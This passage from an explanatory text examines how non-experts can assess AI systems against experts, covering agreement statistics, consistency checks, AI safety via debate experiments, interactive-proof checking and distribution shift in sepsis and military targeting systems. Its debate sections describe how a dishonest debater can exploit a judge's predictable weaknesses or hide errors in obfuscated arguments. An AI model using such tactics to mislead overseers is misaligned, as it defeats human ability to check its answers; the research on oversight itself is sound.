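Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third cancels the experts' edges and leaves the square of the AI's edge, 0.54 × 0.54/0.36 = 0.81. The AI's edge is therefore 0.9 and its accuracy is 95%. Each expert's edge is 0.54/0.9 = 0.6, which is an accuracy of 80%. The overseer has learned that the AI is more accurate than the experts, and by how much, without knowing any of the answers.

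This calculation needs three assumptions. One is that the AI and the experts do better than chance. Because −0.9 is also a square root of 0.81, the same agreement rates would occur if the AI were right 5% of the time and the experts 20%. An overseer can usually rule that out safely.

Another assumption is that each party is equally accurate whether the correct answer is yes or no. Suppose three impostors ignore the scans and say "no tumour" at random 90% of the time. Any two of them agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of scans, and the calculation gives each an accuracy of 90%. If half the patients have tumours, the impostors are right only half the time. A method that A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979 avoids this assumption by estimating accuracy separately for each kind of case, using every combination of answers instead of just the agreement rates.

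Both calculations assume independent errors, which is the assumption most likely to fail. The next table shows how the result of the simpler calculation changes if two parties share mistakes.

| | AI and first expert agree | AI and second expert agree | Experts agree | True accuracy (AI, first, second) | Calculated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors independent | 77% | 77% | 68% | 95%, 80%, 80% | 95%, 80%, 80% |
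| AI shares the first expert's errors | 95% | 68% | 68% | 80%, 80%, 80% | 97%, 97%, 69% |
| Experts share errors with each other | 77% | 77% | 90% | 95%, 80%, 80% | 80%, 95%, 95% |

In the second row, a developer might have trained the AI on the first expert's past decisions. All three parties are equally good, but the AI and the first expert look excellent, while the second expert looks poor because her errors are independent of theirs. In the third row, the experts may have attended the same medical school and learned the same mistakes. The AI is much better than they are, but the calculation almost exactly swaps their accuracies with the AI's.

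The calculation measures how closely each party's answers follow whatever they all have in common. If they have only the truth in common, it measures accuracy. Suppose instead that they all learned from a textbook that is right 90% of the time, and each departs from it through independent slips. An AI that matched the textbook 99% of the time would score as 99% accurate but would be right only 89% of the time. Adding a fourth or fifth party who learned from the same textbook wouldn't reveal the problem.

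These methods work badly on panels of language models because the models share so many errors. Kohli tried Dawid and Skene's method on the nine models. It scored 70.7% on one set of questions, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. On another set, it scored 89.5%, compared with 88.7% for the vote.

The estimates are also sensitive to chance. With 100 questions, the experts' agreement rate could easily come out at 72% or 64% instead of 68%. The AI's calculated accuracy would then be 91% or an impossible 101%.

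An overseer who can get the right answers to even a few questions should use them to test the assumptions. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure accuracy and find shared mistakes. In the second row of the table, the calculation predicts that the AI will make about 3 mistakes in 100 cases. If the overseer followed up 100 patients, she would find about 20 mistakes and would know that the AI had been copying somebody's errors.

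### What disagreement can prove

Some conclusions need no assumption about independence. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) asks which combinations of scores are logically possible given the answers people or systems gave. If two experts disagree on any question, they can't both have perfect scores. If they agree on every question, their scores must be equal, but could be anything from zero to perfect.

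Counting how often two systems disagree puts a limit on how accurate they can both be. If they disagree on 30 questions out of 100, at least one of them is wrong on each of the 30, so they have made at least 30 errors between them. At least one system has therefore made 15 or more, so they can't both be more than 85% accurate. A clinic that needed both systems to be at least 90% accurate could set an alarm to go off at more than 20 disagreements. The alarm would always mean that at least one system had fallen short on those 100 questions, but it wouldn't show which one. It also wouldn't go off if both systems made the same 40 mistakes.

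Corrada-Emmanuel shows that even one system's answers rule out some scores. Suppose a system sorts ten items into categories A and B. Before it answers, there are 286 possible combinations of how many items truly belong in A, how many of those it gets right and how many of the Bs it gets right. If it puts four items in A and six in B, only 35 combinations remain possible. For example, if seven items are truly As and only one of the system's six B answers is right, the other five B answers must be misplaced As, so the system sorted exactly two As correctly.

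These 35 possibilities still range from a score of zero to a perfect ten, so the logic can catch failures but not measure competence.

### What contradictions can prove

A system can also contradict itself. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed testing AI systems that outperform people by looking for contradictions. People may be unable to tell whether such a system's answer is right, but they can still notice when two of its answers can't both be right. The researchers found that a chess engine gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get worse and then better again, although a record can only improve. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

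A novice can run many consistency checks. If a system gives a bill a 70% chance of passing and a 50% chance of failing, she can tell that at least one number is wrong without knowing anything about politics.

A contradiction proves that the system has made an error, but not that people would do better. The best chess engines beat every human player, including those who can spot contradictions in the engines' evaluations. To compare the system with experts, an overseer would have to give the experts the same checks. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, ran similar checks on AI models that compare pairs of answers. They showed each pair twice, in opposite orders, and counted how often the verdict changed. They also counted how many verdicts would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, since a judge who prefers A to B and B to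 C shouldn't prefer C to A. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. People did no better, with inconsistent verdicts on about a third of pairs in complex tasks.

Consistent answers can still be false. The forecaster in the earlier example who reversed every probability would pass this kind of check, because the probabilities for an event and its opposite would still add up to 100%.

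Gorbett and colleagues measured how many shared errors a check for contradictions can miss. They gave pairs of models opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, anyone can see that they share an error. If both accept the false claim and reject the true one, a novice can't tell them from two models that are right. In their example of 100 such pairs of claims, both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs and also accept the true one in 6 of those. The novice can prove that the models share at least 6 errors but can't detect the other 4. In the experiments, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the check exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers.

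Consistency can still be useful evidence of accuracy. Feng and colleagues compared thirteen models and found that the more consistent ones generally did better on two benchmarks with human-labelled answers (rank correlations of about 0.8 and 0.9). This link may not hold if developers train their systems to pass consistency checks. When Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers on models' internal activity, using both claims in each pair, the classifiers' errors were often consistent with each other, so no such check could detect them. An overseer should therefore prefer checks that the developer is unlikely to have trained on, such as rewording her own questions or asking for the same forecast in a different unit.

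### When a trusted expert and the AI disagree

In the earlier example, the expert is right 80% of the time and the AI 95%, with independent errors. They disagree on 23 questions out of 100, and the AI is right on 19 of those. If both kinds of error do equal harm, the overseer should follow the AI when they disagree, but she should be only 83% confident in its answer, not 95%. When they agree, she can be 99% confident in their shared answer (76/77).

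Suppose a second expert, also right 80% of the time, agrees with the first. If yes and no were equally likely to begin with, the odds in the AI's favour are 0.95/0.05 = 19, and the odds in the experts' favour are 4 × 4 = 16. The AI therefore still has a 19/35, or 54%, chance of being right. If the experts instead share errors as in the third row of the earlier table, both are right in 75% of cases and both are wrong in 15%, so the odds in their favour are only 5. The AI's chance of being right rises to 19/24, or 79%. This is Goldman's point that the smaller side can be more likely to be right than the larger one.

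Real overseers rarely know these accuracies, but they can learn from past disagreements. Suppose a clinic looks up 40 cases in which its dermatologist and its AI disagreed about a mole and a biopsy later settled the question. If the AI was right in 30, that is good evidence that it is usually right when they disagree. The clinic should count disagreements about rare conditions separately, because the AI may be wrong in most of those.

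If there is no biopsy, the clinic can ask a second expert, who doesn't know which opinion came from the AI, to judge the disputed cases. The first expert would be a poor choice because she would probably repeat her original answer. Even an independent second expert will understate the AI's advantage if she makes mistakes. If the AI is right in 83% of disagreements and the second expert is right 80% of the time, she will side with the AI in only 0.83 × 0.8 + 0.17 × 0.2 ≈ 70% of them. The figure will be lower if she trained with the first expert and makes the same errors.

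Sometimes the overseer has to decide before anyone can settle the disagreement, and has no record of similar disagreements. She then knows that someone is wrong but not who. The disagreement is a good reason to run another test or to choose the action that is easier to reverse. For example, a biopsy of a suspicious mole does little harm if the dermatologist was right to call it harmless, but leaving a melanoma alone could be fatal.

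An overseer who checks only disagreements will miss the mistakes that the expert and the AI share. Suppose the expert is wrong in 20 of every 100 cases and the AI in 5. If their errors are independent, the expert will be right on 4 of the AI's 5 mistakes, and those cases will show up as disagreements. But if the AI learned from the expert's past decisions, all 5 of its mistakes might also be hers. They would then disagree on only 15 cases, and the AI would be right in every one. The overseer could discover the AI's 5% error rate only by also checking a random sample of the cases on which they agreed.

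## Judging by arguments, explanations and debate

When an expert and an AI system disagree, the overseer can ask both for their reasons. Suppose an engineer tells a mayor that a bridge can safely carry lorries, but an AI system says it can't. If the system points out that the engineer's calculation uses a span of 30 metres while the drawing gives 40, the mayor can check the drawing. Goldman calls this direct justification. The novice believes the conclusion because she can see that the premises are true and support it.

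She will rarely get that far. Most of the premises will be about things like metal fatigue, which she can't check. Even if she accepts them all, she may not be able to tell whether they support the conclusion, and the other side will usually say they don't.

In indirect justification, the novice uses the argument as evidence about whoever is arguing. Suppose the engineer answers every objection the system raises, but the system never answers his. The mayor can't tell whether the engineer's answers are right, but a good explanation for the one-sided exchange is that the engineer knows more, which would also make him more likely to be right about the bridge. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority and treats it as a fallible sign of expertise. He puts even less weight on quick, smooth replies, because a coached witness can produce them too.

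Levy thinks dialectical superiority is of little use when apparent experts conflict. An industry lobbyist who has rehearsed the arguments about climate change will have a plausible reply to everything. Levy expects such people to outshine real experts "every single time", unless the experts are also skilled debaters. Both sides then seem to have good answers, which may partly explain why these disputes last.

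If experts answer every objection in 90% of debates and impostors do so in 30%, seeing a speaker do it triples the odds that the speaker is an expert. If well-prepared impostors do it in 85%, the odds hardly change. Language models are close to the second case, since they produce fluent replies, like visible reasoning, just as easily when they are wrong. A mayor who watches an engineer and a language model argue about a bridge may therefore learn more about how well each one debates than about the bridge.

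### Two copies of one model

One response to Levy's objection is to make both sides equally good at debating. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. If the debaters are copies of one model, neither is more polished or better prepared, and the main difference between them is that one is arguing for the true answer.

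A typical debate goes like this:

1. The overseer asks a question with two possible answers.
2. Each copy of the model gets one answer to defend, whether or not the model would have chosen it.
3. Both copies write an opening argument without seeing the other's, because speaking second can be an advantage.
4. For a fixed number of rounds, each copy reads what the other has written and attacks it.
5. The judge reads the transcript and picks an answer.

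Developers can also train a model by having copies of it debate and rewarding the winner. They hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, which would make telling the truth the best strategy. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge can question it.

### What the theory promises

Suppose two debaters disagree about the total of about a million receipts. The judge asks each of them for the totals of the first half and the second half, and checks that the two add up to that debater's overall total. If they do, the debaters must also disagree about at least one of the halves. The judge picks a half they disagree about and repeats the process. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single receipt, and the judge can settle the dispute by reading it.

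Irving and his co-authors proved that a judge with limited time who hears a single argument can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check once someone supplies them. They also proved that if two debaters argue as well as possible, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers believe this class is much larger. It includes questions such as whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. A written proof might have to cover every possible reply, but two debaters can play the game out, and the judge only has to see who won.

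The proof assumes that the judge makes no mistakes in the part left to her. This matters because a dishonest debater can choose where to lie. If the judge tends to misread 7 as 1, the debater can steer the dispute towards a receipt with a 7 on it. A small, predictable weakness in the judge could therefore decide many debates.

The honest debater also has to be able to find the lie. That is easy with receipts, but someone can know that a conclusion is false without knowing which step of the argument is wrong. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one error, which neither debater can locate. If the honest debater challenges a step at random, the judge will find the step sound 999 times out of 1,000. She then can't tell the honest debater from someone raising baseless objections to a good argument.

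Researchers call these obfuscated arguments. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a version of debate in which the second debater estimates how likely each step is to be true, so it doesn't have to identify the false one. Its guarantees depend on further assumptions about the arguments.

### People as judges

The largest recent experiment with human judges had encouraging results, though they were weaker than they look from the headline figures. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgements from non-experts. The questions covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each participant chose between a true statement and a false one, then got help from AI and chose again. In the debates,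 two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each had three turns of up to 100 words.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate on their question. It fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong statement in half of the set-ups.

Participants chose between two statements, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The debate group's percentages correspond to 38 right answers out of 92 at first and 53 at the end. Guessing would produce at least 53 right answers about 9% of the time, so the final score is not clearly better than chance. The group also started below 50%, partly because the researchers made sure that about half of the participants began with a false belief about the topic. If everyone had dropped their first answer and guessed, accuracy would have risen by nearly nine points on average, more than half of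 the actual gain.

The improvement was statistically significant, so this is fair evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs. But an overseer who relied on debate would still have been wrong 42% of the time. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them.

Pooling several judges' answers helped. When Carro and colleagues reanalysed the data by combining people's answers into group decisions, with more weight for confident people, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. A plain majority vote reached 62.5%. One would expect gains of roughly this size from averaging out individual mistakes. About 61% of the individual judges in the combined data were right after the debate, and a majority vote of three such judges would be right about 66% of the time if their errors were independent. Group discussion made no difference (63.0%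 of members were right before it and 62.2% after).

People's confidence after a debate also helped predict whether they were right. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the judges.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on questions about which people already had strong opinions. Their 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, assessed claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks do. The AI systems, both GPT-4o, could cite reference sources, and the judges could ask them questions.

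| | Right before | Right after | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (448 sessions) | 63.2% | 70.1% | 0.231 |
| Single adviser (448 sessions) | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.335 |

A lower Brier score is better, and someone who always says "50%" gets 0.25. People who had talked to a single adviser were right more than half the time, but they were so overconfident that they scored worse than 0.25. Those who had seen a debate scored only slightly better than 0.25.

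Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. The single adviser lowered accuracy most among mainstream judges, from 63% to 56%. When these judges started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, only 40% kept their answer.

Earlier experiments produced higher scores when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) in which non-experts correctly answered 88% of questions about a text that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote the text to the judge. Debate has helped less with the harder problem of an overseer who has all the documents but can't understand them.

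### Does the judge beat simple deference?

In these experiments, the single adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time. That is a good way to test whether people can recognize a bad argument, but the AI systems that overseers want to use are usually right. If a system is right 90% of the time, an overseer who accepts everything it says will also be right 90% of the time. Any protocol for judging the system's answers therefore has to make the overseer more accurate than deferring would.

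The COVID-19 results show how much this matters. From the figures that Rahman and colleagues report, judges ended up agreeing with the single adviser 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong. If they would react in the same way to a more reliable adviser, their accuracy would be:

| Adviser is right | Judge always defers | Judge questions the adviser, then decides | Judge sees a debate |
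|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 61% | 70% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 90% | 79% | 70% |

Debate is the best option in the first row and the worst in the last. The calculation is rough, because people might trust an adviser more if they knew it was usually right, and a more capable model might make debates more informative. But it shows that even if debate beats an adviser that is wrong half the time, it might not help with one that is nearly always right.

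Recchia and colleagues ran the missing comparison. They told people that an AI system was right most of the time but not always, and then gave them questions on which it was right 75% of the time. They chose questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language that hardly anyone speaks, so that participants would already know few of the answers.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, discussed them with a language model and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have got by copying the model's answers. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers, which is like a debate with one round. This group scored 73% and the other half 69%, a difference too small to establish that the arguments helped overall. The arguments did seem to help when the model was wrong.

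Some participants caught the model's errors by questioning it. In 72 conversations, a participant gave the right answer although the model had originally chosen the wrong one. In 20 of these, the model switched to the right answer on its own. In 40, the participants got it to contradict itself, worked out the answer from separate facts, or both. Questioning of this kind is about as close as a novice gets to Goldman's direct justification. It would be harder with a system whose false statements are all consistent with each other.

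The second study gave people much more time. Each of 106 participants answered 48 questions, doing about 20 minutes of online research on each one after seeing the AI's answer. Half also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up. This group got 73% right and the other half got 74%, so neither group did better than if they had just accepted the AI's answers.

Researching the question also made people more confident in the AI's answer, even when the answer was wrong and they could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. A wrong answer about surgery may contain five true statements and one false one, and someone who looks up only the true ones will find the answer more convincing.

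Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answers and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, though two others did very badly. The group is too small to support strong conclusions, but the AI's answers may have held back the best researchers.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier, more hopeful experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022). On questions of factual knowledge, participants who ended up with the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up with the wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If people had beaten the model through clever cross-examination, one would expect longer conversations to produce better answers.

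This fits the simpler strategy of deferring whenever you don't know the answer. It doesn't prove that cross-examination was useless, since people probably have longer conversations about harder questions. On questions about a long text, conversation length made no difference, and deferring doesn't explain why people beat the model on those questions too.

As of 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight protocol did better than judges who were given only a modern leading model's argument for its own answer.

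### AI judges and the gap in ability

Developers would like AI systems to do the judging, because people are slow and expensive. The results so far are mixed. Carro and colleagues found that reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though chance might explain the drop. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. In the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o matched the human judges at about 70%, and reached 78.5% when the researchers told it to judge as a person with a particular background and beliefs.

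Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer a plausible explanation of when debate helps. In their version of debate, one model solves a programming or logic problem, a critic says whether it agrees with the solution, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. They tried five combinations of models and compared the results with judging without the critic. The critic helped in three combinations and made no measurable difference in the other two.

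In all three successes, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judges mostly summarised the critic's opinion without testing it. One of these judges checked the work in 67% to 82% of the reviewed cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

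Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rounds of argument added nothing. A human overseer might therefore do nearly as well by getting one independent critique and spending her time checking it. The critic must be better than she is, which almost any competent critic will be if she is a novice. She must also find something in the critique that she can check, which is harder.

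The outlook is worse when the debaters are far more capable than the judge. Elasky and colleagues cite work by Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025), who used four games to measure how often a weaker AI system can oversee a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success rates fell in all four games as the overseen system became stronger. Recchia and colleagues describe a more encouraging result from the same work, in which judges did equally well with stronger debaters. But the questions in that case did not get harder, and people want stronger systems so they can ask harder questions.

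Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability between the judge and the debaters is moderate. A judge who is nearly as good as the debaters has little to learn from them, and one who is much worse can't evaluate what they say. This idea is tentative because they did not vary the gap directly, and because their human judges, who were probably the furthest behind the debaters, benefited from debate when many of the AI judges did not.

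### A conversation as a series of checks

An overseer can also question a single system in a way that limits how often it can fool her. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) borrows this method from computer science. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. The verifier asks for details and checks them. She rejects the claim if a check fails and accepts it if enough checks pass.

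A check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, no matter how cleverly the system answers. Asking the system to explain itself doesn't meet this standard, though it may help the overseer decide what to check next.

Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the overseer carries out correctly, and let *c* be the lowest chance that she does carry it out correctly. A false claim can be sure of failing only if the check would expose it and she makes no mistake, so its chance of passing is at most

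1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

For example, a quick random test can check whether someone has multiplied two large grids of numbers correctly. A wrong result fails the test at least half the time, so *q* is 0.5. If the overseer makes no mistakes, requiring five passes reduces the chance of accepting a wrong result to 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If she carries out only 90% of the tests correctly, a wrong result can pass each one with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, and she needs six passes to get that chance below 5%.

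Her own mistakes also cause her to reject true claims, because one failed check is enough for rejection. If the AI always answers properly, a true claim survives *n* checks with a probability of at least *cⁿ*:

| Checks she carries out correctly | Passes needed to keep false acceptances below 5% | Lowest chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 100% |
| 99% | 5 | 95% |
| 90% | 6 | 53% |
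| 80% | 6 | 26% |

So the method needs checks that a person can get right almost every time. Splitting a hard check into several easier ones can help, but only if the person is less likely to make a mistake on any of them than on the original.

To save work, random checks must also be powerful, meaning that a false claim would fail a large share of them. Zhang and colleagues use the example of an AI system that draws up a conference schedule and says there are no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that a speaker's two sessions do not overlap, and checks some at random. If the schedule breaks only one of 200 requirements, each random check has a 1 in 200 chance of finding the fault. She would need about 600 random checks, all passed, to keep the risk of accepting a bad schedule below 5%, so it would be quicker to check all 200 requirements once.

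For many expert claims, nobody knows a suitable check. A novice who is told that a mole is malignant, for example, can't break the claim into parts that she could test and that would probably expose a mistake. In a machine-checked proof, by contrast, a program tests every step. Zhang and colleagues also have not yet measured how often real people make mistakes in these checks. They used language models to simulate both roles in the conversations, and the accepted answers were more accurate than the rest only for some tasks and models.

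### Choosing an answer and choosing an expert

The mayor could use a debate to decide whether the bridge is safe or whether the AI system is a better engineer than her own. Debate is much better suited to the first purpose. When two copies of a model debate, one of them always loses, so the result can't show that the model is competent. If the system debates the engineer instead, the result depends partly on which of them argues better, which was Levy's objection.

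She could hold many debates and count how often the judge picks the answer that the system itself prefers. But the count would depend heavily on how good the judge is. Suppose a judge is right 57.6% of the time, as people were in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, whichever answer the system prefers. If the system is right 95% of the time, the judge will side with it in

0.95 × 0.576 + 0.05 × 0.424 = 56.8%

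of the debates. If it is right only 80% of the time, the judge will side with it in 54.6%. It would take more than 3,000 debates with each system to tell the two apart reliably, while a few dozen questions with known answers would usually be enough.

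## When conditions of use differ from conditions of testing

A few dozen questions with known answers can show how good a system is at questions of that sort, but an overseer will use it on her own cases. Researchers call a difference between the cases in the test and the cases in use distribution shift. Suppose an army tests software that labels vehicles in aerial photographs, then moves it to another region. Three things could change:

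- The mix of cases. More of the vehicles are military, but each one looks just as it would have in the test.
- The inputs. Snow covers the ground, and the developer trained the software on summer photographs.
- The relation between inputs and right answers. The enemy starts moving ammunition in bread vans, so a photograph that used to show a civilian vehicle now shows a military one, even though every pixel is the same.

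These changes often happen together but need different remedies. An overseer can correct for a new mix with arithmetic. New inputs require new tests, and if the right answers have changed, she also needs a new answer key.

### The same error rates, the opposite ranking

In the earlier vehicle example, the analysts correctly labelled 90% of military vehicles and 95% of civilian ones, and the software 80% and 99%. The software was more accurate overall when one vehicle in ten was military. Now suppose that half of them are, and that all four rates stay the same:

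- Analysts: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 95% = 92.5%
- Software: 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 99% = 89.5%

The analysts now lead by 3 points, although neither they nor the software has changed. The software tends to miss military vehicles, which hardly affected its score when there were few of them.

To find where the ranking reverses, let *s* be the share of vehicles that are military. The two are equally accurate when

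0.90*s* + 0.95(1 − *s*) = 0.80*s* + 0.99(1 − *s*),

which simplifies to 0.10*s* = 0.04(1 − *s*), so *s* = 0.04/0.14, or about 29%. Above that share the analysts are more accurate, and below it the software is.

The comparison of harm also changes with *s*, the share of vehicles that are military. If a miss is *m* times as harmful as a false alarm, the analysts do less harm than the software when *m* is greater than 0.4(1 − *s*)/*s*. That threshold was 3.6 when a tenth of the vehicles were military, but it is 0.4 when half are. The software is then the better choice only if a false alarm is more than 2.5 times as harmful as a miss.

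A change in the proportion of military vehicles also changes how far anyone should trust a single flag. When 100 vehicles in 1,000 are military, the software correctly flags 80 of them and wrongly flags 9 civilian ones, so 90% of its flags are right. When only 10 in 1,000 are military, it correctly flags 8 of them and wrongly flags about 10 civilian ones, so more than half of its flags are wrong.

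### Reweighting the test results

The calculation for the vehicles is an example of reweighting. An overseer takes the accuracy for each group of cases in the test, multiplies it by the share of that group she expects in use, and adds up the results:

expected accuracy = Σ (expected share of group × accuracy on group).

If testers recorded results separately for each group of cases, a non-expert can recalculate overall accuracy for a different mix of those groups. In the invented diagnosis example, the AI correctly diagnosed 97% of ordinary patients and 60% of unusual ones, while the doctors correctly diagnosed 92% and 85%. The AI was more accurate overall when one patient in ten was unusual. At a specialist hospital where three in ten are unusual, the AI would get 85.9% right and the doctors 89.9%. The two are equally accurate when one patient in six is unusual, and the doctors are more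 accurate when the proportion is higher. A hospital manager can work this out without knowing any medicine, but only if the developer provides the results for each group.

The new estimate is less certain than the old one. The vehicle test included only 100 military vehicles, so the software's 80% has a standard error of 4 points. This error had little effect on the overall score when military vehicles were a tenth of the total. Once they are half, it adds 2 points of uncertainty, so the analysts' 3-point lead could be luck.

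The overseer also needs to know the new mix of vehicles, which she can sometimes estimate from how often the software flags one. If the military share is *s* and the software's error rates haven't changed, it flags a share *f* = 0.80*s* + 0.01(1 − *s*) of all vehicles, so *s* = (*f* − 0.01)/0.79. A rise in *f* from 8.9% to 40.5% would then mean that the military share has risen from 10% to 50%. But a new camera that makes tractors look like tanks could produce the same rise, so she should have someone check a few of the flagged vehicles before she trusts the estimate.

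Reweighting can't help with kinds of cases that were missing from the test, because the test gives no accuracy for them. Suppose a fifth of the new photographs show snow, which the test never included, and the rest are like the test. The software gets 97.1% of the other four-fifths right, which is 77.7% of all the photographs. Its overall accuracy could be anything from 77.7%, if it gets every snowy photograph wrong, to 97.7%, if it gets them all right. For the analysts, the range is 75.6% to 95.6%. Because the ranges overlap, the old test no longer shows whether the software or the analysts are better.

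### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. Epic, a company that sells electronic health records, offers American hospitals a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an external validation of the model (a test by people other than its developer), using data from 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

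The Michigan team measured the model's AUC, which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation of the two groups gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At the alert threshold they tested, the model raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

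The gap comes partly from different definitions of sepsis, as well as from different patients. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise. An overseer who finds that a system does worse locally should first check whether both evaluations used the same reference answers, because retraining the system on local patients won't settle a disagreement about what counts as sepsis.

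Even so, the Epic sepsis model's results varied a lot between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUCs of 0.47 to 0.83 for external validations of the first version, so at worst the model did no better than guessing. Another research team found that it did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A likely explanation is that very sick patients without sepsis look more like patients with it. A larger share of sepsis patients can't lower the AUC by itself, because the AUC compares one patient who has sepsis with one who doesn't.

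*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, by Samuel Finlayson and colleagues (2021), describes how the Michigan hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020 because, with the COVID-19 pandemic, many patients now had fevers without bacterial sepsis. In a separate study of 24 hospitals, Wong and colleagues found that the share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21% as the pandemic began. Someone who attributed that rise to a change in the mix of patients would have concluded that sepsis had become much more common.

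Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that Epic trains this version on each hospital's own data and uses a definition of sepsis agreed on by medical experts. These changes address both earlier criticisms, and the results are better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 over 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. Performance still varied between institutions and most alerts were false, so the study recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients.

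### When patients type the question

A system can also get different inputs because different people use it. In the earlier trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, the models alone identified the right condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The gap was smaller for choosing the right course of action, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home, which the models alone did in 56.3% of cases and people using them in fewer than 44.2%.

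The models had only the details that participants thought to mention. Neither scores on medical examinations nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how poor the results would be. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. A developer could show this by repeating the trial with real users, but not with a higher examination score.

### Opponents who adapt

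Unlike diseases, armies study the software used to detect them. Suppose that 80 of the 100 military vehicles in the test were in the open and 20 were under camouflage nets. The software found 76 of those in the open and 4 of those under nets, for its overall score of 80%. If the enemy learns this and covers every vehicle, the software will find only 20% of them. The analysts, who found 74 in the open and 16 under nets, would find 80% of the covered vehicles. Against an opponent, the result on the hardest group matters more than the average, because the opponent influences how many vehicles fall into each group. The opponent may also invent a disguise that no test included.

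Finding out what went wrong is harder too. A hospital can usually learn whether a patient had sepsis, but after an air strike there may be no reliable way to tell who was in the building. People the system never flagged get no follow-up (the selective-labels problem again), so an army could know something about the system's false alarms but almost nothing about the people it should have flagged and didn't.

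The right answer can also change after someone has recorded it. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* mentions an American strike on a girls' school in Iran that was listed as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives an example in which a brigade sends drones to attack a tank formation it spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The commander approved an attack on the formation, and it's unclear whether that approval covers individual tanks that may have been part of it.

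### Lavender and its 90%

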